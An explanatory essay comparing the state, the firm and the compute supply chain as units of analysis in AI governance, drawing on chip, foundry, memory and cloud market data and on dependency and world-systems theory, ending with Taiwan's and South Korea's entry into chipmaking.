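# State, firm or compute supply chain: the unit of analysis in AI governance and the world-systems critique of country-level analysis

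## What is a unit of analysis, and why does AI governance have three candidates?

A unit of analysis is the kind of thing an explanation is about. A study of why some countries grow rich, for example, has the country as its unit. Writers on AI governance (the laws, company policies and international agreements that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence) use three units, and they rarely say which one they are using. Some explain events by what states do, some by what the companies that develop AI do, and some by the supply chain that produces and uses AI chips.

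The argument over units is much older than AI. Social scientists who study whole societies have most often used the country as their unit. For decades, dependency theorists and world-systems analysts have objected that countries are parts of one larger economy, and that studying them separately hides the relations that make some rich and others poor. It is hard to judge whether this objection applies to AI without knowing what a unit of analysis does and who depends on whom in AI computing.

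### Four things that need not coincide

People easily confuse the unit of analysis with three related ideas. The unit of observation is the kind of thing researchers collect data on. The bearer of responsibility is whoever should answer for an outcome, for instance by paying for it. The point of intervention is where someone applies a rule or control.

Suppose a city's health department finds that children in some neighbourhoods have far more lead in their blood than children in others. The department wants to explain a difference between neighbourhoods, so the neighbourhood is the unit of analysis. Its data come from blood tests, one row per child, so the child is the unit of observation. A court deciding who should pay may choose a manufacturer that kept selling lead paint after learning that the paint poisoned children. The cheapest point at which to stop the harm may be when a landlord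 lets a flat, because the city can require an inspection before anyone signs a lease.

So the four answers are the neighbourhood, the child, the manufacturer and the lease. Confusing them leads to mistakes. The lease is a good place for a rule because landlords are easy to find, but that does not make landlords the cause. Old housing may explain the pattern very well, but it cannot be held legally responsible. The choice of unit also changes the explanation, even when the blood tests stay the same. The age of the buildings matters most in a comparison of neighbourhoods, but among children on a single street, what matters may be which toddlers chew the window sills.

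### Training, running and compute

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large collection of numbers. Training sets those numbers. Computers feed examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the target, and adjust the numbers slightly, repeating this for weeks. Engineers call running the finished model inference, which means calculating a reply to a request. A developer does most of the training before release, while inference happens with every request.

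Both jobs consist mostly of arithmetic, and compute is the field's word for the capacity to do it. Compute comes from AI chips, which perform huge numbers of calculations in parallel, with thousands of chips working together in one data centre. Chips and the time to run them account for 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs.

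Adding up compute across different chips requires a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimates, uses the H100-equivalent, based on the Nvidia chip that was most common in AI work in 2023 and 2024. To convert another chip, Epoch AI divides its peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, therefore count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses chips' specifications, and real performance varies. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, a study of where cloud companies keep their AI chips, also warn against treating compute as a uniform commodity, since hardware that excels at one task may do much worse at another.

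### From lithography machine to user

Lehdonvirta and colleagues divide the compute supply chain into companies that design chips, those that fabricate and package them, those that install them to provide compute, and those that use the compute to develop or deploy AI. The chain can also usefully include suppliers of machines and memory at one end and users at the other.

To make the most advanced chips, a factory needs an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines. *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026) describes a record $13 billion quarter, orders likely to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028, and customers already eager to secure machines for 2030.

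Chip design and chip manufacture are separate businesses. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, by Epoch AI's estimate. The American company Nvidia accounted for about half of them and for over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity; the second figure is higher because Nvidia's chips are more powerful on average. Google came second by number of chips. Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei had smaller shares, with Huawei at roughly 6% of chips in 2025. Designers do not consistently disclose their sales, so most of the estimates behind these shares have 90% confidence intervals spanning a factor of about two. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia numbers and least confident in Amazon's. Nvidia leads even allowing for this uncertainty, but the smaller designers may rank in a different order.

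Most AI chip designers don't own chip factories. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all send their designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all the world's AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC held a record 72.5% of the market for making chips to other companies' designs, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These percentages cover all kinds of chips, including phone chips, so they understate TSMC's share of AI chips. Among the big designers, only Huawei uses a separate manufacturing chain, which it turned to after US export controls restricted its access to TSMC.

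An AI chip also needs memory fast enough to keep its processor busy. High-bandwidth memory is the chip's most expensive component, and in late 2025 it was perhaps the tightest limit on how many chips the industry could make. Three companies supply most of it. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives South Korea's SK hynix 50% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18% (the total exceeds 100%, presumably because of rounding). Samsung may have since taken the lead. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports that the investment bank Bernstein put Samsung's third-quarter sales at $8.7 billion and SK hynix's at $7.6 billion. Both figures are rough, because Bernstein inferred them from regional export statistics. The memory goes to TSMC, which joins it to the processor in a step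 called packaging. Epoch AI estimates that all the components of the chips from four large designers cost about $53 billion in 2025, excluding the buildings that house the chips.

After packaging, manufacturers mount the chips on boards, which go into servers in data-centre racks, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the think tank IAPS. The company that runs a data centre or sells its computing power is the operator, whoever owns the building. The largest operators are cloud companies, which rent out computing on demand. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26% of the $168 billion market for cloud infrastructure services, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, and Oracle and Alibaba 4% each (Haranas 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). That market includes more than computing for AI. The nearest measure for AI chips alone is ownership, which is more concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon,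 Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But ownership doesn't show who uses the chips, because the big cloud companies rent out much of what they own and rent some of what they use (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Owners*).

Developers train the models. The frontier developers, which make the most capable ones, include OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI divisions of Google and Meta. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic still got almost all their compute from cloud companies at the end of 2025. OpenAI got its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. In another estimate, Epoch AI put OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute at about 10% to 15% at that time, and found that all the top developers together probably used less than half. That share may grow considerably within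 a few years. At the end of the chain are the users, such as a person who types a question into a chatbot or a bank that builds a model into its own software, and each request they make adds to the work done in data centres.

### The three candidates

When the state is the unit of analysis, the actors are governments, and companies and chips are things a country has, lacks or regulates. Lehdonvirta and colleagues describe three ways a state can exert power over AI. It may have jurisdiction over the developers, as the United States does, over a market where they want to sell, as the European Union does, or over the territory where the data centres stand. The state is also the unit behind many headline figures. For example, Epoch AI adds up company data by nationality to estimate that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute. Adding up the data this way is harmless, but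 a reader who treats the 5% as something that one actor called China holds and can direct is making a further assumption. Critics use the term "methodological nationalism" for the general habit of treating the nation-state as the natural container of social and economic life.

If the firm is the unit, the actor is a company, usually a frontier developer. Its managers decide what to train, how much to spend on testing and when to release. States matter mainly as sources of rules and contracts, and the rest of the supply chain as inputs to buy. This is the natural unit for asking why one developer held a model back while a rival with similar chips released one. But a company's boundaries can be as hard to draw as a country's. Google designs chips, sells cloud computing and develops the Gemini models. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025,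 largely because of the chips it designs itself. Its model developers share that compute with Google's other businesses and with paying customers. An analyst who writes about "Google" may mean the laboratory or the whole corporation. Developers and operators have also become harder to tell apart, since Anthropic and SpaceX, which bought the developer xAI in 2026, have both entered the top ten in the cloud ranking that Haranas reports.

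The compute supply chain is a stranger candidate because it doesn't make decisions. It is a set of dependencies, defined by who needs what from whom and who could refuse to supply it. Particular states and companies matter for the positions they occupy in the chain. Some events are hard to explain with any other unit. Epoch AI notes that in 2025 demand for AI chips pushed up the price of memory for smartphones, cars and games consoles, because the same few companies supply all of those industries. No government or single company planned that outcome. It came from the structure of the chain, and in particular from a chokepoint, a step with so few suppliers that everyone downstream depends on them.

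Better data would not settle which unit to use, because the same data can be grouped in several ways. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues used the websites and customer interfaces of six large cloud companies to list 187 cloud regions, which are clusters of data centres that customers can choose to rent from. For each region they recorded the provider, the country and which of five Nvidia chips were on offer. They then totalled the regions by country in a second table, which has 39 rows. They label the unit of analysis "cloud region" in the first table and "country" in the second. In the stricter vocabulary, the region is what they observed and the country is what they drew conclusions about. They also had to decide what to count as a country, and they listed Hong Kong separately from mainland China, partly because its legal system is partly separate. The same 187 regions could be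 grouped into six rows, one per cloud company. Grouped by chip designer, the regions with AI chips would form a single row, since the census covered only Nvidia's chips.

### An invented case

In a hypothetical deal, a Chinese developer rents a data centre in Malaysia to train a new model. A Singaporean company operates the site. An American company designed the chips, and TSMC made them in Taiwan.

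This event can be classified in more than one way under each unit of analysis. If the unit is the state, it might count as Chinese AI development, as growth in Malaysia's computing industry, or as American technology leaving American control. If the unit is the firm, the researcher has to decide whether the event is the developer's training run or the operator's sale. If the unit is the supply chain, it could be a routine delivery at one step or a way around a chokepoint at another. The researcher could also collect data at the Malaysian site, from the operator's customer list or from the chip designer's sales records. If the finished model does harm, any of several parties might be held responsible, and the company best placed to prevent a repeat may have done nothing wrong.

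## Why do dependency theorists and world-systems analysts refuse to treat countries as separate cases?

Dependency theorists and world-systems analysts object to separate country studies because they think a country's wealth depends heavily on its place in an international division of labour. Both schools argued against modernization theory, the leading account of development in American social science after the Second World War. *Wallerstein after ’68* (Chian, 2025) describes its best-known version, which the economist Walt Rostow published in 1960. According to Rostow, all countries pass through the same stages on the way to a mature capitalist economy, and the poor ones are at an earlier stage. On that view it makes sense to study countries one at a time and ask what the rich ones did right.

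### From unequal trade to dependence

Raúl Prebisch, an Argentine economist at the United Nations Economic Commission for Latin America, gave the argument its vocabulary of centre and periphery. In *The Economic Development of Latin America and its principal problems*, Prebisch (1950) argued that the benefits of technical progress had spread through all classes in the industrial countries but had not reached the periphery to anything like the same extent. He accepted the reasoning behind the standard advice of his day but rejected its assumption that the periphery would share these benefits. Under that advice, Latin America would supply the industrial countries with food and raw materials and lose nothing by having few factories of its own. As factories became more productive, their goods would become cheaper, so a coffee grower would get more machinery for each sack of coffee.

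Prebisch's commission had found that manufactured goods were becoming more expensive relative to raw materials, although faster technical progress in industry should have made them cheaper. The economist Hans Singer published a similar argument in May 1950, the same month Prebisch's study appeared in English. Toye and Toye (2003), in *The Origins and Interpretation of the Prebisch-Singer Thesis*, define the shared claim as a long-run fall in the net barter terms of trade between primary products and manufactures. For a coffee exporter, the terms of trade are the price of coffee divided by the price of the manufactures it buys. If the ratio drops from 100 to 80, the exporter must ship 25% more coffee to buy the same machines. Economists still argue about how large and how steady the fall has been.

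Another of Prebisch's examples doesn't depend on that trend. Latin American countries needed dollars to buy machinery, and they earned dollars mainly when the United States imported something. But American imports had shrunk to at most 3% of American national income, so even a well-run country could run short of dollars because the United States imported so little relative to its income. Prebisch still blamed some Latin American governments for inflation, and he thought governments in the region could improve matters by building up industry with the help of exports and well-directed foreign investment. So in his work the country is still the actor that can solve the problem, even though much of the cause lies outside it.

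Love, in *Raul Prebisch and the Origins of the Doctrine of Unequal Exchange*, notes that later writers adopted Prebisch's terms but changed them extensively. One of them was the economist Andre Gunder Frank. Frank (1966), in *The Development of Underdevelopment*, argues that today's rich countries may once have been undeveloped but were never underdeveloped. He uses "underdevelopment" for the condition of a "satellite", a place whose economy was shaped by centuries of dealings with a richer "metropolis". In his account, underdevelopment is as modern as the metropolis because the same process produced both.

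Frank's clearest case is Brazil. The world economy turned one region after another into an exporter, among them the Northeast and the interior of Minas Gerais. Each prospered for a time, then lost its market or its productivity, and investors left. São Paulo did better, building Latin America's largest industrial base during the two world wars and the Depression. But Frank argues that it did so partly at the expense of other Brazilian regions, which became its satellites, and that foreign interests were increasingly taking control of its industry. He concluded that poor countries could now develop only independently of most of their ties to the metropolis, but the later growth of South Korea and Taiwan cast doubt on that forecast. The Brazilian history fits both his theory and a simpler one, in which any region that depends on a single export suffers when demand for it falls. To test one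 against the other, he would have needed similar regions that stayed out of the world market, and he thought that hardly any existed.

In *Dependency and development in Latin America*, first published in Spanish in 1969, the sociologists Fernando Henrique Cardoso and Enzo Faletto (1979) argue that foreign interests take effect through relations among classes within the dependent country, and that outside forces do not mechanically determine what happens there. A foreign mining company, for example, needs local people who gain from its presence and have enough power to protect it. Two countries with the same export can therefore develop quite differently, depending on which groups win control of the state.

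Cardoso and Faletto also distinguish three things that Frank tends to treat as one: how diversified an economy's production is (underdevelopment), what role it plays in the world market (centre or periphery), and who controls its decisions (dependence). These can vary separately. Argentina and Brazil had begun making their own capital goods while foreigners still controlled much of their industry, and China, Egypt and Cuba had won some freedom of decision without the production or incomes of a rich country. A dependent country could therefore grow, which Cardoso called "dependent development" in other work.

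Dependency theorists often studied countries one at a time and in great detail, but they refused to treat any country as if it were isolated.

### Wallerstein's larger unit

Immanuel Wallerstein, the American sociologist who founded world-systems analysis, went further and dropped the country as his unit of analysis. He came to the problem through studying Africa. According to Goldfrank (2000) in *Paradigm Regained*, he studied in Paris with Georges Balandier, who taught that the colony, not the tribe, was the proper unit for studying social change under colonial rule. A passage in the course reader *SO581 World System Perspectives* (2025) explains that colonial law tightly limited what a tribe's governing institutions could do, so nobody could understand them on their own. Wallerstein later applied the same reasoning to countries. Even in his doctoral thesis, which compared Ghana and the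 Ivory Coast, he did not treat the two as independent cases, as Calhoun (2023) points out in *Immanuel Wallerstein and the Genesis of World-Systems Analysis*. He described both as parts of a changing world order that events in West Africa were helping to change.

By 1974 Wallerstein had taken a much bolder position. In *Theoretical Reprise*, the last chapter of his history of the sixteenth-century world economy, Wallerstein (1974) accepts only small, self-sufficient subsistence economies and world-systems as real social systems. He excludes national societies because a real social system must contain a more or less complete division of labour, and no modern country does.

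In *World-Systems Analysis*, his 2004 introduction to the field, Wallerstein explains that the hyphen in "world-system" marks a system that *is* a world, meaning a zone with its own division of labour that cuts across many states and cultures. Such a system need not cover the planet. The modern one began in parts of Europe and the Americas in the sixteenth century and only later spread to the whole globe. It is a world-economy because no single government rules it. In *Patterns and Prospectives of the Capitalist World-Economy*, Wallerstein (1984) contrasts this term with the ordinary phrase "world economy", which suggests that national economies came first and then began to trade. In his account, the larger division of labour has existed since the sixteenth century and shaped the states.

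The choice of unit changes what needs explaining. In the late 1940s and 1950s, Marxist historians argued over how feudalism gave way to capitalism. Maurice Dobb looked for the causes inside England, while Paul Sweezy looked to trade across a wider European and Mediterranean zone. Wallerstein sees this as a dispute about the unit of analysis, although neither side called it that. If each country is a unit, historians have to explain why capitalism began separately in each one, for local reasons, but if the world-economy is the unit, they have only one beginning to explain.

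Wallerstein's 1974 essay *The Rise and Future Demise of the World Capitalist System* extended the argument to the twentieth century. Goldfrank explains that it attacked the ideas that feudalism survived in places like Latin America and that socialist countries existed. If a landowner gives labourers part of the crop instead of wages and sells the rest on the world market for profit, Wallerstein would call this a form of capitalist employment. Someone who looks only inside the country may call it feudal and conclude that the country still has a stage of history to go through. Wallerstein said much the same about states that had nationalised their industries. In a passage quoted in a *Book Review* from the World Socialist Movement, he says that their enterprises still had to seek efficiency and the best price in a capitalist world market.

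Wallerstein also disagreed with his predecessors about what poor countries could do. According to Chian, he rejected Prebisch's hope that replacing imports with local manufactures would lead to independent development. Goldfrank reports that Frank recommended breaking most ties with the metropolis, while Wallerstein and his collaborator Terence Hopkins thought "de-linking" impossible and futile.

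Wallerstein would also reject the company as the unit of analysis. He regards states, firms, markets, households, classes and ethnic groups as institutions that grew up inside the world-economy and depend on one another. Firms need states to protect their profits, and they need many states so that they can get around a hostile one by working with a friendly one. States compete to shape the world market in favour of some firms against others. They are sovereign in law, but Wallerstein points out that even the most powerful state cannot decide everything for itself.

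### How the core stays ahead

Wallerstein's explanation of inequality starts from the textbook result that in a perfectly free market with many sellers, buyers can bargain the price down until almost no profit is left. Large profits therefore require a market with few sellers. He calls this a quasi-monopoly, since complete monopolies are rare and a few firms that avoid competing on price can make nearly as much profit.

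In Wallerstein's account, a few firms develop an important new product, and a strong state helps keep competitors out through patents, trade restrictions, subsidies, tax breaks or its own purchases at generous prices. The state may also stop weaker states from protecting rival producers, or write regulations that only large firms can afford to follow. When the firms with this quasi-monopoly trade with producers who face many competitors, they gain part of the profit those producers make. Wallerstein calls this unequal exchange.

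A quasi-monopoly eventually erodes as excluded firms lobby against it, other states sponsor competitors, and patents expire. Wallerstein suggests that it lasts about thirty years, long enough for its owners to accumulate a great deal of capital, which they then move into the next leading product. The old product becomes an ordinary competitive business and spreads to countries with lower wages. In 1800, textile production was possibly the most core-like activity, and England and a few of its neighbours dominated it. By 2000, factories almost everywhere made textiles, and the work was among the least profitable. Aircraft and genetic engineering had taken its place, and a few countries again dominated.

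"Core" and "periphery" therefore primarily describe production processes, and only secondarily places. Core-like processes are relatively monopolised, while peripheral ones are relatively competitive. Core-like processes cluster in a few strong states, which Wallerstein calls "core states" only as shorthand. A semi-peripheral state has a fairly even mix of the two kinds of process, but no process is itself semi-peripheral. His examples of such states in 2004 were South Korea, Brazil and India. Semi-peripheral states work hardest at moving up, and they compete mostly with one another because a relocating industry can't go to all of them at once.

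The definitions of core and periphery have a weakness. In 2004 Wallerstein said that "core-periphery" meant the degree of profitability, which followed from monopoly, whereas in 1984 he had also listed mechanisation and labour content. If high profit is what makes a process core-like, the statement that core-like processes are profitable is true by definition. The link between profit and monopoly could turn out to be false, but testing it would require measuring monopoly separately. High profits for a firm also don't necessarily mean high incomes in its country, because the owners may live elsewhere or pay little tax, and most people in a core state don't work in its leading industry.

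### Four errors in comparing countries

Dependency theorists and world-systems analysts make four objections to ordinary comparisons of countries. Researchers treat the cases as independent when they aren't. They mistake a relation between countries for a trait of one of them. They assume that every country could do what one country did. And they assume that the process they are studying is contained within national borders.

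Statisticians know the charge about independence as Galton's problem. In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in several hundred societies. Francis Galton asked how many of them had simply copied their customs from one another, since a custom that spread from one source to ten societies is closer to one observation than to ten. The same difficulty arises when a researcher asks whether schooling makes countries rich and fits the equation

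$$y_i = a + b x_i + e_i$$

where $y_i$ is income per head in country $i$, $x_i$ is its average years of schooling, $b$ is the effect of an extra year and $e_i$ is everything else. If other countries matter, the equation needs another term:

$$y_i = a + b x_i + r \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij} y_j + e_i$$

Here $w_{ij}$ measures how closely country $i$ is tied to country $j$, for instance by trade, and $r$ is how strongly the incomes of those other countries affect its own. If a researcher leaves the term out, it becomes part of $e_i$. The estimate of $b$ is then wrong if schooling is correlated with the missing term, and the margin of error is likely to be wrong too.

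Galton worried about copying, which makes $r$ positive. The world-systems argument implies that $r$ is sometimes negative, because one country's advantage comes at another's expense. If two countries are tied only to each other, with $w_{ij} = 1$, $b = 1$ and $r = -0.5$, and one of them adds a year of schooling, its income rises by 1.33 units and the other's falls by 0.67. If both add a year, each gains 0.67. A researcher who saw the first country succeed alone and concluded that both could gain 1.33 by doing the same would overestimate each country's gain by a factor of two.

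But $r$ need not be negative everywhere. Prebisch wanted full employment in the United States because prosperous Americans would buy more from Latin America, which is a case of positive $r$. The equation still has one row per country. Galton's problem calls for a better model, which researchers can build without giving up countries. World-systems analysts further object that the ties $w_{ij}$, and perhaps the schooling, are products of the system and so can't serve as its independent causes.

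Dependency theorists and world-systems analysts also object that country-level analysis treats relations as traits. A person is a creditor, for example, only if somebody else owes them money. Prebisch gives the economic example of Latin American countries, which had great trouble staying on the gold standard and were often condemned by foreigners as if they lacked discipline. When Britain ran into somewhat similar difficulties between the wars, people began to understand that a country's position might be part of the cause. Strong government may be another example. In Wallerstein's account, states become strong partly because core-like industries operate in them and the owners of those industries want protection, whereas the common view is that effective states make countries rich. If causation runs in both directions, a comparison of rich and poor states will overstate what a poor one could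 gain by reforming its civil service.

An invented example illustrates the charge that comparing countries assumes all of them can do what one did. A good sells for 100 and takes three steps, each of which costs 10. Country A designs it, B makes the parts and C assembles them. Only A knows how to design it. B and C face plenty of competition, so they get 10 each, which just covers their costs, and A gets the remaining 80. Someone comparing the countries would see that A earns 80 for its step and B earns 10, and would advise B to move into design, which appears to be worth 70 more.

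Suppose B follows the advice and learns to design the good as well as A does. The two now compete until the price falls to cost, which is 30 for the three steps together. Design then earns 10, the same as making parts. The 70 was a reward for being the only designer rather than for design itself, so it disappeared once B could design the good too.

An orthodox economist would reply that the 70 has gone to buyers, who now pay 30 for something that used to cost 100, and that people who couldn't afford it before can now buy it. If a quarter of the buyers live in B, its residents save an average of 17.5 for every unit sold worldwide, so B may have made an excellent decision even though its designers earn nothing extra. This is a good reply, and it shows that the example is about who gains, not whether anyone does. Who gains depends on where the buyers live and on whether A has meanwhile found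 another product that only it can make. If A has, everyone may be better off while the gap between A and B remains.

The result also depends on the assumption that the price falls all the way to cost. With only two designers, the price might settle at 60, which would leave a profit of 30 on each unit. B would then gain by entering, but less than half as much as the comparison implied. Wallerstein thinks markets with a few sellers are normal, so he should expect many real cases to look like this.

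Last, national borders may not match the process being studied. They can be too narrow, as Sweezy thought England's were for explaining the rise of capitalism, or too wide. In Frank's account of Brazil, São Paulo grew richer while the regions that supplied it fell further behind, and a national average would hide that. In the invented example, the product needs all three countries, and a researcher could not understand any one country's industry from its national accounts alone.

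These objections apply more to careless comparisons than to all comparisons. A researcher can address them by modeling trade ties, asking how a policy would work if many countries adopted it, and using regional data. Those methods don't address Wallerstein's larger claim that there is one system and that countries are its products. Several kinds of critics reject that claim, including the Marxist historian Robert Brenner, who stresses class relations within countries, and the sociologist Theda Skocpol, who thinks that states act for reasons of their own.

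### Two attempts at measurement

Much of the evidence for the critique is historical narrative, and Wallerstein acknowledges that some critics call his propositions untested or untestable. In *The Stratification of the World-Economy* (1986), Giovanni Arrighi and Jessica Drangel tried to test the prediction that the world has three fairly stable zones, even as particular industries rise and decline. No statistical office records how monopolised each production process is, so they used gross national product per head as a stand-in for each country's mix of core-like and peripheral activities. They then plotted how much of the world's population lived at each income level, on a logarithmic scale, at several dates between 1938 and 1983.

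The plots had three humps, which they took to be the periphery, the semi-periphery and the core. Of the states for which they had data, 95% were still inside or on the boundary of their 1938–50 zone in 1975–83, and these states held 94% of the population. Among the few that moved up, Japan and Italy reached the core, and South Korea and Taiwan rose from the periphery to the semi-periphery.

This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of Rostow's theory, in which poor countries should have been moving steadily through the stages. It supports Wallerstein's mechanism less strongly, because incomes could stay in the same order for other reasons, such as slow change in political institutions or levels of education, and income per head doesn't show where the income came from. Counting states on a boundary as stable also makes stability easier to find. And because the plots are weighted by population,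 a single large country can change the overall pattern. China's growth since 1983, for example, has moved over a billion people out of the poorest group.

Another kind of study examines the exchange between countries. It builds on the economist Arghiri Emmanuel, whose 1969 book *Unequal Exchange* deeply influenced Wallerstein, according to Chian. Emmanuel argued that when low-wage countries trade with high-wage ones, value passes to the high-wage side, because a day's work in a low-wage country buys much less than a day's work in a high-wage one. Wallerstein adds a reason why some wages are so low. If a worker's family grows food or sells small goods, the household can survive on a wage that would not support it alone, so the employer benefits from the rest of the family's work.

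Hickel, Hanbury Lemos and Barbour (2024), in *Unequal exchange of labour in the world economy*, estimated the size of the transfer from 1995 to 2021. They used input-output tables, which record what each industry in each country buys from every other, to trace working hours from where people did the work to where others consumed the result. In 2021 the global North consumed 906 billion hours of Southern work and supplied 80 billion in return, a net flow of 826 billion hours. Paying for those hours at Northern wages for the same level of skill would have cost €16.9 trillion. Southern wages were 87% to 95% lower than Northern wages at equal skill, and Southern workers did 90% of the world's work for 21% of its income.

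The count of hours is more reliable than the sum in euros. The hours are an accounting result, with the usual errors of large trade tables. The €16.9 trillion also depends on a judgement that an hour of Southern work should earn as much as an hour of equally skilled Northern work. Many economists would object that skill is only part of productivity. Two equally trained machinists will produce very different amounts if one has newer machines and a reliable power supply, and employers can pay the more productive one more.

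An unequal exchange of labour hours also does not show that the South loses by trading. On these figures, it gave about 11 hours for each hour it received. If making the same goods at home would have taken 20 hours, it still gained from the trade. Economists have made this argument since David Ricardo. Emmanuel answered that poor countries lack the machines to make the goods faster because earlier exchanges drained away the surplus that would have paid for them. Data on today's hours cannot settle that claim, because it concerns how these countries would have developed under different terms of trade.

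## Does the critique survive its critics and the rise of Taiwan and South Korea?

Wallerstein's critics doubt that trade between countries can explain as much as he claims, though few deny that it matters. Taiwan and South Korea add a factual difficulty, since both were poor in 1960 and now make chips that almost nobody else can make.

### Class relations

Trade can grow for a long time without making workers much more productive. Brenner bases his case against Frank and Wallerstein on this point in *The origins of capitalist development* (1977). Suppose foreign merchants start paying well for grain. A lord whose workers are serfs can get more to sell by making them work extra days on his land. The serfs have little reason to take care with better tools, and the lord won't lose his estate if his neighbour's yields are higher. But a farmer who rents land and hires workers for wages has to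 sell his crop to pay the rent, so if a neighbour finds a cheaper way to grow it, he must catch up or go out of business. Brenner thinks that only this second arrangement leads to continual innovation. Polish lords and English farmers both sold into growing markets in the sixteenth century, but the lords tightened serfdom as they sold more grain to western Europe, while English farming moved towards wage labour.

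Brenner argues that Wallerstein can explain why the world economy grew, why regions specialised and how wealth moved between regions, but not why output per worker kept rising. He accepts that capitalism can help to keep some places poor but denies that the rich countries needed this in order to grow, whereas Frank runs the two claims together.

Wallerstein answered in 2004 that wage labour is only one of the ways capitalists control workers, and not the most profitable one. He added that class struggles can be understood only within the whole world-system. On that view, a Polish estate worked by serfs could be part of a capitalist system. But his answer is mostly about what to call the estate. It doesn't explain why English farms became more productive, and Brenner's argument is stronger on that point.

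His victory does not justify studying countries one at a time, because foreign demand helped give Polish lords a reason to tighten serfdom. Cardoso and Faletto had already argued that outside interests work through classes at home. Kvangraven (2020) defends dependency research in *Beyond the Stereotype*. She points out that most dependency theorists studied this interaction and that few besides Frank treated outside forces as the main cause, but she accepts that the criticism applies better to world-systems analysis.

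### States and war

In a 1977 review that Filomeno quotes at length in *Relaxing structuralism*, Theda Skocpol objects that Wallerstein derives the strength of states from their place in the world market. She thinks he largely ignores older institutions, the threat of revolt and pressure from rival states. The Dutch Republic fits his account poorly, since it had the leading economy of the seventeenth century but a loose federal government. Skocpol also accuses him of arguing backwards, by saying that something had to happen because the system later needed it and treating the cases that don't fit as accidents.

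The political scientist Aristide Zolberg agreed in 1981 that outside forces had shaped France and England, but he thought Wallerstein vastly exaggerated how many of them came from the world economy. A hostile neighbour is an outside force too, and its ruler may want territory or security more than trade.

Wallerstein replies that he wants to abolish the distinction between economic and political explanation, so he can't be reducing one to the other. This reply is weak because without some such distinction, nobody can ask whether a government acted from fear of invasion or for profit, and the answer matters a great deal in Taiwan's case. Filomeno gives a better reply, that later world-systems analysts, especially Giovanni Arrighi, gave states and other actors more independent influence. That concedes much of Skocpol's point but barely weakens the critique of country-level analysis, because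 military rivalry is a relation between countries, and a researcher who studied only one of them would miss it.

### Can anyone test it?

Wallerstein answers critics who want testable hypotheses with the old joke about the drunk who looks for his key under the street lamp because the light is better there. His point is that researchers shouldn't choose their questions based on what data are available. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't specify what evidence would count against his theory. He says the real contest is over who can explain long-term change more plausibly, which leaves open how to tell when an explanation has lost.

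Kvangraven borrows the philosopher Imre Lakatos's idea of a research programme, in which researchers can test and revise specific hypotheses that surround a core one. Her core hypothesis is that capitalist development tends to widen the gap between rich and poor countries. She admits that some dependency theorists argued in circles. Frank, for example, treated dependence on exports as a mark of a dependent economy, though many rich economies depend on exports. She also thinks many in the tradition would accept two conditions that the economist Sanjaya Lall set in 1975: dependence must refer to something rich countries don't have, and it must demonstrably harm development.

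Lakatos also had a harder requirement, that a healthy programme predict new facts and not just explain away surprises, so calling South Korea an exception isn't enough. In Kvangraven's version, catching up is unlikely and difficult, which is at least a claim about odds. *Escaping the periphery*, by the political economist Robert Wade (2018), cites a World Bank study which found that of 101 countries that were middle-income in 1960, only 13 had become high-income by 2008. If 60 had done so, the core hypothesis would be hard to defend. It predicts a low number, but so does the theory that most poor countries have bad governments. The claim about odds is therefore testable and has done fairly well, but the explanation for those odds remains open.

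### How Taiwan and South Korea entered chipmaking

By Wade's figures, average income in Taiwan rose from about 20% of the American level in 1970 to 80% in 2010. South Korea's rose from 10% to 70%, and Brazil's only from 15% to 30%. Chipmaking came to play a large part in the growth of both Asian countries, though they entered the industry in different ways.

Taiwan's chip industry started with a government laboratory, the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), which opened in 1973. Three years later ITRI licensed a chipmaking process from the American company RCA and sent engineers to the United States to learn it. Its pilot factory was making chips for watches by 1977, and in 1980 ITRI spun off a company, UMC. Wade also describes a government office that contacted Taiwanese engineers at companies such as IBM, paid for them to visit and helped them move back.

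In 1985 Taiwan's government recruited Morris Chang, a former Texas Instruments executive, to run ITRI. He founded TSMC two years later. A government fund put up just under half the money, and the Dutch company Philips put up a little over a quarter and supplied technology licences. Private Taiwanese investors supplied the rest, some reluctantly and under official pressure. TSMC made only other companies' designs, so its customers didn't have to worry that it would compete with them. American start-ups that couldn't afford a factory were obvious customers.

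South Korea relied on large family-controlled business groups. For two decades the government had steered low-interest loans to groups that met its targets, especially for exports, and by the early 1980s Samsung was big enough to survive years of losses on chips. It entered the market for DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, in 1983, using a design licensed from the American company Micron and manufacturing technology from Sharp of Japan. Prices soon collapsed, but in 1986 the United States pressed Japan to agree to stop selling chips below a fair price. Memory became more expensive, and Korean companies gained customers. That year a state research institute also brought Samsung, Hyundai and Goldstar into a joint project to develop a more advanced memory chip. By the early 1990s Samsung was the world's largest DRAM maker. Hyundai's chip business later became SK hynix.

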